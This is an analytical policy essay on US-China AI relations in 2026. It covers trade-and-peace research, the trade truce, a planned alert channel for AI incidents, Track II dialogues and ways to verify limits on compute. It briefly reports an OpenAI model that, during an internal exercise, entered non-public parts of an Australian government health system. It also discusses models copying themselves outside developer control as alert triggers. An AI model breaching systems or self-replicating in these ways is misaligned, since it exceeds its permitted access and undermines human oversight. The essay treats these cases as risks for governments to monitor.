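In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips in return for China's promise of stronger AI safety measures. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He also considers a broad détente in AI neither realistic nor desirable.

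The bargain looks poor in the basic race model, because the leader gives up some of its lead in exchange for precautions by the laggard, which matter only if the laggard wins. It looks better in the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which the loser's system can also do harm. Singer's view of the danger is closer to this version, since he writes that people could misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause a catastrophe anywhere. On that view, Americans benefit from Chinese precautions, but it is still unclear whether they must give up some of their lead to get them.

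Singer says little directly about why the deal is a bad one, but the rest of his article suggests that it is unnecessary, because Chinese researchers have begun to take extreme risks seriously for their own reasons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has developed its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that its results resembled his company's. Singer therefore recommends narrow talks about how to test models, which both sides need anyway. Mixing safety with export controls has also gone badly before. At talks in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. If China could get chips in exchange for safety measures, its negotiators would have a reason to withhold those measures until they were offered chips.

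The exchange would also be lopsided, because the United States could not take back chips it had delivered, whereas China could quietly drop a promise about safety tests, and outsiders might not notice for months. Renting China access to the chips would work better than selling them, because the United States could cut off access if China broke its word. But Chinese leaders turned away H200s to avoid depending on America, so they would be unlikely to want computers that Americans could switch off. They might ask for chipmaking machines instead, and supplying those would shrink the American lead far more.

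## Trade, science and exchange as ways to keep relations friendly

Governments can also try to improve relations through ties that have nothing to do with AI, in the hope that a friendlier rival will worry less about coming second. Trade gives both countries something to lose in a conflict. Joint research lets scientists learn whom they can trust on the other side and gives them common methods and standards. Students and visiting experts see what the other country is doing, which might prevent another mistake like the missile gap. Researchers have studied trade far more than the other two because records of trade and wars go back more than a century.

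### Does trade prevent wars?

Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, examined almost 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. They compared each pair's "fatal disputes", military clashes that killed at least one soldier, with its trade over the previous seven years. They measured trade as a share of GDP and used the figure for the state that depended on it less, since that state is freer to fight. Two neighboring minor powers with little trade had a 0.86 percent chance of starting a fatal dispute in any year. With a lot of trade, the chance was 0.58 percent, about a third lower. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one fatal dispute would fall from 23 to 16 percent.

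Countries at peace also find it easier to trade, so peace could be causing the trade. Oneal and Russett took account of each pair's earlier disputes and found that past trade still helped to predict new disputes. Fatal disputes also reduced trade, by 33 percent the following year and 26 percent the year after. Their method is a fairly good test of whether trade or peace came first, though something else might still cause both.

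"A lot" of trade here means only 1.25 percent of GDP. American trade with China was about 2 percent of American GDP in 2024, so if the finding applies to great powers, the two countries already have this benefit and need only keep it. Trade mattered less than the other influences in the study. Belonging to many of the same international organizations reduced fatal disputes by 43 percent, and democracy in both countries reduced them by 86 percent.

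Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found nearly the opposite. Her data covered 270 military disputes and 14 wars from 1870 to 1938. Extensive economic ties made disputes more likely. They had no influence on wars, although 14 wars are too few to show much either way. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, replied that trade still reduced conflict between 1950 and 1992.

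*On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017) traces the disagreement mainly to how each side measures trade. Barbieri used the share of a country's total trade that is with one partner. A country that trades little, but almost entirely with one neighbor, depends heavily on that neighbor by her measure but hardly at all by Oneal and Russett's.

Morelli and Sonno discuss a 2008 study by Martin and colleagues, which found that trade between two countries makes fighting less likely, but that each one's trade with everyone else makes it more likely, because a country with many other partners depends less on any one of them. Morelli and Sonno reran the analysis with a single measure, the trade between two countries as a share of all their imports, and also found that mutual dependence reduced conflict. The effect was weaker for countries far apart, so trade may do less to prevent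 conflict between two countries on opposite sides of the Pacific.

World War I is the usual counterexample, because Britain and Germany fought despite being among each other's best customers in 1914. One war can't refute a claim that trade lowers the risk by a third, but it shows that trade may fail to prevent a war between major powers, the kind that matters most here.

Fearon's commitment problem is one explanation, since German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. In the earlier example of a rising and a declining state, trade would have removed the motive for attacking only if losing it at least doubled the cost of war. If superintelligence caused a much larger shift in power, ordinary trade would probably not be enough.

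### Expected trade, and trade as a weapon

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect than the trade they have. A country that depends on imports and expects to lose them may fight while it still can. Japan, for example, bought most of its oil from the United States until the American embargo of 1941, and attacked that December.

Copeland studied 40 episodes involving great powers between 1790 and 1991. According to Morelli and Sonno, trade had almost nothing to do with a quarter of them. Copeland's theory fitted almost all of the other 30, while the older idea that trade keeps the peace by making war costly fitted only about a tenth. But Morelli and Sonno object that Copeland looked only at conflicts that happened, so his cases leave out any wars that trade prevented.

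Oneal and Russett tested Copeland's theory by assuming that leaders expect recent trends to continue. They compared pairs of states that had reached the same high level of trade. The yearly chance of a fatal dispute was 0.61 percent if trade had been rising and 0.55 percent if it had been falling, a small difference and the opposite of what Copeland's theory predicts. However, past trends are a poor guide to what leaders expect, since a single embargo can suddenly change their expectations.

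Governments can also use trade ties against each other, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence". Many economic networks depend on a few central points, such as a payment system or the only supplier of a machine, and a government that controls one can spy on other countries or cut them off. American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths both cut off supplies.

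Such weapons may sometimes help keep the peace, because a government can show it is serious by imposing sanctions that also hurt itself, without moving any troops. But they also give the other side a reason to end the tie. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks governments have overused them and risk a cycle in which every control leads to retaliation. American and Chinese experts who met in Beijing in October 2025 agreed that a complete economic break would be "unbearable", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

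### The truce of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi called a truce in the trade war that same month. In 2026 they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the results of the earlier meetings included bodies to manage trade and investment and a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods. The Board of Trade held its first meeting, by video, on November 13.

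The truce runs for only short periods. The two governments agreed in September to extend it by two months, and China put its part into effect on November 9, a day before the truce was due to end, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). It now expires on January 10, 2027.

Neither side has shown much trust. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it promised. Its rare-earth exports are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China had learned to fulfill its promises "step by step", which lets it hold something back if Washington becomes tougher. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, an American senator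 introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status.

Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group calls the arrangement a "tactical truce" in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026). She expected it to last through 2026 because both governments could use the time to prepare for the next contest. The United States is looking for other sources of processed rare earths, and China is trying to do without American technology.

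If Copeland is right, the most dangerous period is when each country still needs the other's goods but expects to lose them. Replacing those imports in preparation for the next contest could remove one motive for conflict, because a country would no longer have to fear an embargo, but it would also have less to lose from a war.

Hsiao also warns that a truce made by leaders could end "at a leader's whim". Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which gives little assurance about their successors. Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors diplomacy, heard on a trip to Beijing and Shanghai that Chinese foreign policy experts don't trust Trump himself to keep his deals.

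### What tension has done to science

In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to investigations of university scientists. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 scientists in the United States who had Chinese co-authors to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups looked alike before 2019. Afterward, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the others.

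They were also more likely to stop publishing. By the end of 2021, 92 percent were still active, compared with 95 percent of the others. The losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. Many scientists switched topics, which offset some of the lost funding, but this did not help scientists who worked in the most sensitive fields, were of Asian descent or were early in their careers.

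The study can't fully separate rejections by agencies from a drop in applications by scientists. The pandemic may also have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. Still, the change began in 2019, and *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) also dates the slowdown in research exchange to that year. It adds that many Chinese scientists have left the United States.

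This is good evidence that bad relations harm joint science, but it doesn't show that joint science improves relations. Scientists who work together may come to trust each other without influencing their governments.

Official scientific cooperation has narrowed too. The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and renewed it regularly until it lapsed in August 2024. That December they renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The renewed agreement can keep scientists in contact, but it offers little direct help with AI safety.

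Exchange can clear up some misunderstandings. The experts who met in Beijing in 2025 noticed that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so American and Chinese officials could agree on a sentence about AI safety and mean different things by it. The group recommended more joint research and easier visas for Chinese scholars attending conferences on chips and AI.

Opponents can reasonably reply that such conferences also spread knowledge of how to build better chips and models, which would shorten the American lead. Exchanges in medicine or climate science would avoid most of that risk but reveal less about whether the other side is racing to build superintelligence.

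### Can outsiders make a difference?

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik doubts that donors would find easy gains in promoting world peace. Nuclear nonproliferation is a partial exception, which the essay describes as underfunded even compared with charities that fight poverty.

Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict report* for Founders Pledge, which advises donors, puts the chance of a war on the scale of World War II or larger at about one in three over the next 100 years. The estimate combines three approaches: the modern record of about two major wars per century, a statistical model in which most wars are small and a few are enormous, and a model in which war has become less likely since 1945. How much weight to give each is a matter of judgment. If the risk were constant, it would be about 0.4 percent a year.

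*Great power conflict* (Clare, 2023) gives a 45 percent chance of conflict between great powers this century, or about 0.8 percent a year. This is probably higher than an estimate for major wars alone, because it also covers smaller wars. The annual figure is a long-run average, and the risk could be much higher during a close race to build superintelligence.

Founders Pledge found that most of the danger to humanity's long-term future came from failures of cooperation and from new technologies such as AI, so better relations could be valuable even if they never prevented a war. It recommends *Track II dialogue* (talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments) as promising and highly neglected. In its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, Founders Pledge describes the wider field of great-power competition as crowded, but its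 connection with extreme risks as getting little attention. This is compatible with Tomasik's doubt, since a popular cause can have neglected parts.

It is harder to say whether the money does enough good. Suppose a program costing $5 million a year cut the yearly risk of a war that would kill 100 million people by a thousandth, from 0.4 percent to 0.3996 percent. The program would save an average of 400 lives a year, at $12,500 each. If it cut the risk by only a ten-thousandth, each life saved would cost $125,000. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 0.4 percent.) Nobody can measure effects this small, and Founders Pledge warns that such work can backfire. For example, a friendly dialogue might persuade one government that the other would not respond to an attack on a third country.

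### Cheap measures and lasting ones

The costs in this table are rough judgments.

| Measure | Cost | What a crisis could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen the consulates in Houston and Chengdu | Very low | Close them again within days, as in July 2020 |
| Ease visas for students and scholars | Low, with some risk of spying | Reverse the policy at once |
| Support Track II dialogue | Low enough for private donors | Interrupt travel, though participants can still talk online |
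| Cut tariffs | Moderate, since some industries lose protection | Restore the tariffs quickly |
| Keep trading heavily | High if the other side uses the trade as a weapon | Cut trade sharply, but often only for a year or two |

Hsiao favors reopening the consulates because it would send a positive signal without a major concession. But reopening them would require too little sacrifice to count as a costly signal.

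Official ties can also end without a crisis. Werner writes that the two countries had a framework for wide-ranging talks for more than a decade before the first Trump administration ended it. Governments can't end personal relationships in the same way, and a scientist who once worked in Beijing still knows whom to call there. But these contacts fade as people retire or change fields, and since 2019 American scientists with Chinese co-authors have been retiring and changing fields at higher rates than their colleagues.

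## Government talks, alert channels and shared safety research

A scientist in California may know whom to call in Beijing, but can't speak for the US government. If an American AI system broke into the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese leaders would want the US government to tell them whether it was an accident or an attack. The two governments agreed to create a channel for such warnings only in September 2026, more than two years after their first official talks on AI. By mid-November they had not explained how it would work.

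### From Geneva to Beijing

The first talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because the two delegations had different aims, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade, partly because the Chinese officials wanted relief from the chip controls and probably lacked the expertise to compare methods of testing models. The governments did not hold another AI dialogue for 28 months.

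In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi each declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the time and place of the announcement. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had misread radar data would still be making the decision, so human control offers little protection if the warnings are unreliable.

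MacCarthy and Schonander trace the resumption of official talks to April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic let selected organizations use Mythos to protect their systems. By July, the group had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries. It included no Chinese institutions, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials therefore had good reason to want talks about American models they could not examine.

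When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides described its purpose differently. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists, while the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of developing AI and improving its governance to benefit the whole world.

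Chinese commentators distrusted American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. They also expected tighter controls to follow, and these came with the November rule on renting chips.

### The Washington summit

On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for a visit by Xi. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026, *Bessent*). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI.

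*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements together. They are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" (SI) where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Chinese officials, however, still say "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas specialists use it for systems far more capable than people. An official who took "SI incident" in the specialists' sense might not report a problem with an ordinary model.

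The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw this as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That would partly address the worry that the truce depends on two men.

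Neither the United States nor China wants their dialogue to set the world's AI rules, but for nearly opposite reasons. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." China wants global governance, but through the United Nations, which its foreign ministry called the main channel in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

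### Shenzhen and the pledge on military AI

The same disagreement surfaced in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump rejected global regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to keep it under human control. According to the official Chinese account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump also listed superintelligence, farm products and energy among the areas where he wanted more cooperation.

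Bessent announced the next day that the two leaders had agreed on something more specific. AsiaOne quotes him giving three versions of it:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These rules would allow very different things. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule, but perhaps not the third if a general had ordered the operation.

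The Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but doesn't mention an agreement on military AI, so the public evidence for the agreement comes mostly from Bessent. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work by November 28.

Human involvement can also be minimal. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If ten officers had split the approvals and worked around the clock, each would have had at most about 14 minutes per target. David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, so that attack may well have met Bessent's standard.

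### Has the dialogue met?

The dialogue has met once, by China's count. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two countries held their first AI dialogue during the September trade talks in New York. The session evidently wasn't the main business of the day, since China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives it one sentence at the end of a report on trade.

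In their summit statements, the governments then promised another exchange, "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. They still had not announced a date on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later includes what the leaders said about AI but mentions no session of the dialogue. The November round therefore either did not happen or happened without public notice, unless the governments count the leaders' own conversation. The fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, would be an obvious occasion to announce a date.

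### How an alert channel would have to work

Almost all of the channel's design is still undecided. On October 3, a week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as something the United States would propose. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bessent, in remarks released on November 11, gave no starting date or details about how officials would handle alerts. The governments have not said publicly which incidents they would report, who would staff the channel or what the receiving side should do.

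In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Had the system been Chinese, investigators in Beijing might have traced the break-in to an American company that also works for the Pentagon. It is unclear whether such a case would count as a "serious" incident, Bessent's word, and so trigger a warning. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

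If the threshold for sending a warning is too low, officials will receive so many that they stop paying attention, and if it is too high, the first warning may come too late. The governments could avoid some arguments about whether an event is serious enough to report by agreeing on a list of events that call for a warning. The list might include a model copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control, or breaking into a network in the other country.

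A company will usually know about an AI incident before its government does. It may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure, and officials may then spend days deciding whether to alert a rival country. A California law signed in 2025 gave large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is far too slow when that country has already found an intruder in its network. Treasury and trade officials have led the government talks so far, but an alert channel would need cybersecurity staff on duty at night.

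A warning must reach the people who could otherwise make a mistake. In 1995 Norway gave Russia advance notice of a scientific rocket launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile attack. In an AI incident, the receiving government would need to check its networks, hold off retaliating and ask questions. A useful warning may also reveal sensitive information. If an American model got into a Chinese network, the Americans might have to name the software flaw it had used so that Chinese engineers could protect the network. Chinese spies could then exploit the same flaw elsewhere until everyone had repaired it. This risk will tempt governments to send vague warnings.

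*False and withheld warnings.* An attacker could send a false alert as cover, claiming that a deliberate break-in was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI system in a power company's network and think there is a 60 percent chance that it is an attack. They also think that after a real accident the United States would send an alert 80 percent of the time. The table shows how likely an attack would then seem to them. (All the numbers are invented.)

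| Chance that an attacker would send a false alert | Likelihood of attack after an alert | Likelihood of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 27 percent | 86 percent |
| 50 percent | 48 percent | 79 percent |
| 80 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |

In the last row, Chinese officials think an attacker would be as likely to send an alert as an honest government, so they learn nothing from one. The more they trust American alerts, the more an alert calms them and the more silence alarms them. If OpenAI hadn't noticed the accident, no alert would be sent, and a trusted channel would raise their estimate of the likelihood of an attack from 60 to 86 percent. A channel could therefore make a crisis worse unless companies find and report incidents quickly.

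False alarms can do damage even when nobody is lying. A government that disconnected its banks or power stations because of a false alarm would suffer a real loss, and it might ignore the next warning.

### Talks outside government

Outside experts have already worked on some of these problems. The Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University held its 13th round in Dubai in November 2025. More than 30 people took part, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. According to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), a report by Tsinghua's security studies center, CISS, the participants discussed a system for sorting AI risks into tiers and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". They also worked through scenarios about armed groups gaining power and AI systems behaving inconsistently,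 and followed up on the Lima statement by discussing AI and nuclear weapons.

The incident channel lacks a threshold for reporting. A system of risk tiers could help provide one, since officials could agree to report everything above a certain tier. The experts can propose this system, but they can't make officials adopt it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading AI scientists from China and Western countries. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A breach of that red line would be a fairly clear trigger for an alert.

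christian.r (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, quotes the scientists' warning in support of a hotline between the two governments, drawing on earlier work for Founders Pledge. That was more than two years before the governments agreed to set one up. The timing fits the hope that outsiders can prepare ideas for officials to use later, but it doesn't show that the officials got the idea from them. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, so the idea was hardly obscure.

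### Safety research that rivals can share

One objection to joint research is that it may help a rival build better AI. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) argue that this risk depends on the area of research. They consider whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They conclude that verification methods and protocols (agreed procedures) may be suitable areas for rivals to work on together.

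The table applies their questions to four examples. The last two show how other safety research could cause more trouble.

| Research | Possible benefit | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for testing models and reporting incidents | Each side can understand the other's results | Little, unless they also exchange the results |
| Ways to verify what a data center is doing | Governments could check a future agreement | Weak points in chips or networks |
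| Tests of what a model knows about biological weapons | Earlier warning of dangerous models | The dangerous questions and answers |
| Training that makes models follow instructions | Fewer accidents | A way to build more useful models |

The last kind of leak has already happened within the industry. Researchers developed the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers partly to make AI safer, and it then helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. But companies and universities already publish a great deal of this kind of research, so a rival would often learn little from an official exchange that it couldn't read for itself.

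MacCarthy and Schonander want a broader exchange than Bucknall and colleagues recommend, including methods for finding dangerous behavior before release, making models do what their users intend and keeping models inside safe environments. They also suggest joint work on models that anyone can download, because a developer can't easily maintain its safeguards once users have their own copies. Almost all Chinese models are of this type. But MacCarthy and Schonander warn the United States not to use the talks to press China to stop releasing such models, since China would see this as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

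MacCarthy and Schonander want the exchange to follow the idea of "parallel" action, which they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country takes precautions for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. This requires no negotiation, but it works only for precautions that a country would take regardless of what its rival did. If officials know that a model needs six more months of testing but fear losing the race, better advice on how to test it won't remove their reason to hurry. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that put some limits on AI development in both countries. This would address the race more directly, but MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments would first have to rebuild some trust.

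### Are the talks worth having?

Some critics say that talks mean little without action. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) shows that the talks commit neither side to slow down, and Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up.

Game theory supports the critics in one respect, because even in a trust dilemma, a government's promise of restraint is weak evidence that it will be careful. In the earlier example, a government that has decided to race gets a payoff of 2 if its rival is careful and 1 if its rival races too, so it will promise restraint to persuade its rival to be careful. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990. It applies more to general promises, such as keeping AI under human control, than to incident alerts. Chinese engineers could check an American warning against their own network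 records, and if they caught the American government lying, it would find the channel harder to use again.

Another criticism is that China uses safety talks to seek concessions on chips, as it seemed to do in Geneva. So far it has gained none from the new talks. The United States kept chip controls out of the September discussions, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States then tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, where Xi still called for coordination on AI risks. McGuire, who wants to keep the American lead as long as possible, also believes tighter controls need not prevent cooperation on safety.

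But the temptation to bargain remains, because China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue within the trade talks, and the officials who discuss AI incidents also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths. The mismatch in Geneva could also happen again. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior leaders. Paul Triolo thinks sending someone that senior would help only if both sides also brought people who understand AI, cybersecurity and intelligence work.

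Supporters reply that a channel has to exist before a crisis. This is a strong argument, because in the first hours of a crisis officials can't work out what counts as an incident or whom to call. Preparing the channel is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up chips or slowing development.

Having a channel doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. China canceled several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, according to the Pentagon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon. An accident with an AI system would be much more dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan than in a quiet month, and Chinese leaders might refuse to answer during such a crisis.

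The governments could reduce this risk by giving the channel to technical staff with standing orders to answer every message, whatever the state of relations. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting about incidents at sea after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so working-level contact can survive a political breakdown. Each side could also send regular test messages, as operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline have long done, to check that the other is still listening.

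## Verified limits on AI, prepared before they are needed

An alert channel needs two staffed offices and a list of events to report. An agreement to limit AI would need much more, because each government would want proof that the other was complying. Supporters want to develop the verification technology while relations are calm. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of one proposed agreement, estimates that this technology would take one to two years to develop. Trust can disappear much faster, as when President Carter shelved SALT II within weeks of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

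Preparation would also make an agreement less disruptive. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that cutting the power is the one reliable way governments already have to stop forbidden work in a known data center. But that would also stop permitted work, such as a hospital's use of AI to read scans. With better tools, inspectors could leave the permitted work running, and governments would be more willing to sign.

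People who mainly want to stay ahead of China can support this research too. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for both faster work on verification and a longer American lead.

### What to limit

| Limit on | What inspectors could observe | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip sales, factories, cooling equipment, electricity use | Hide chips it bought before the agreement |
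| Training runs | Activity, power use and network traffic of the chips | Train at an undeclared site, or disguise the run as permitted work |
| Deployment | Whether chips run only approved models | Run a copied model on unmonitored computers |
| Research | Code, research plans, staff | Do small experiments in secret |

Proposals for limiting training usually set a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a specific limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Suppose a government hid 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) and each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but 10²⁷ would take almost eight years. A lower limit therefore restricts AI more but is far easier to break in secret.

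### Finding the chips

Declared data centers are the easiest to check. Inspectors can visit them, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. Governments can also track new chips from the factory, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for advanced chips today.

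It is much harder to find chips that nobody has declared, because a small data center looks like any other building.

| Size of site, in H100s | Power | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container |

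The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to find data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A government trying to hide its chips could be harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. They add that their 10,000 figure is based on one study of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

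The strictest proposals would cover sites too small for satellites to find reliably, which is a serious problem for them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find.

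Sales records can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. Governments have good reason to start a register early. If the number of chips doubled every year and governments registered all the new ones, a million missing chips would shrink from 5 percent of the total to 0.6 percent in three years. A register also requires less trust than a limit, because nobody has to stop doing anything.

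Waiting also makes limits harder to verify. As researchers find more efficient methods, fewer chips are enough to build a dangerous model, so the limit has to fall and cover smaller sites. The AI Futures Project assumes that governments have about ten years before computing that nobody can track becomes practical.

### Checking research

A limit on computing power alone would slowly lose its effect, since researchers would learn to do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore lists 28 measures for checking compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. Some are familiar from other fields. AI companies could have resident auditors, just as the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Governments could also pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. Other measures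 aren't ready. For example, an AI system could read a company's code and report only violations, but someone would have to make sure that it saw all the code and that nobody could trick it.

Small experiments are almost impossible to catch. Scher cites a study that found about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips.

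A secret project would also need people, any of whom might report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 percent. With 20 people and a lot of AI doing the research, the chance is 18 percent. However, the Soviet germ warfare program shows that a closed state can keep tens of thousands of people quiet. Scher expects AI to do a growing share of AI research, which would make whistleblowers less useful. On the other hand, constant monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant monitoring of scientists.

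None of these methods shows whether a model is safe. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test for harmful behavior, and that attempts to read a model's inner workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. For now, governments could verify how much computing went into a model much better than they could verify what the model might do.

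### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's plan

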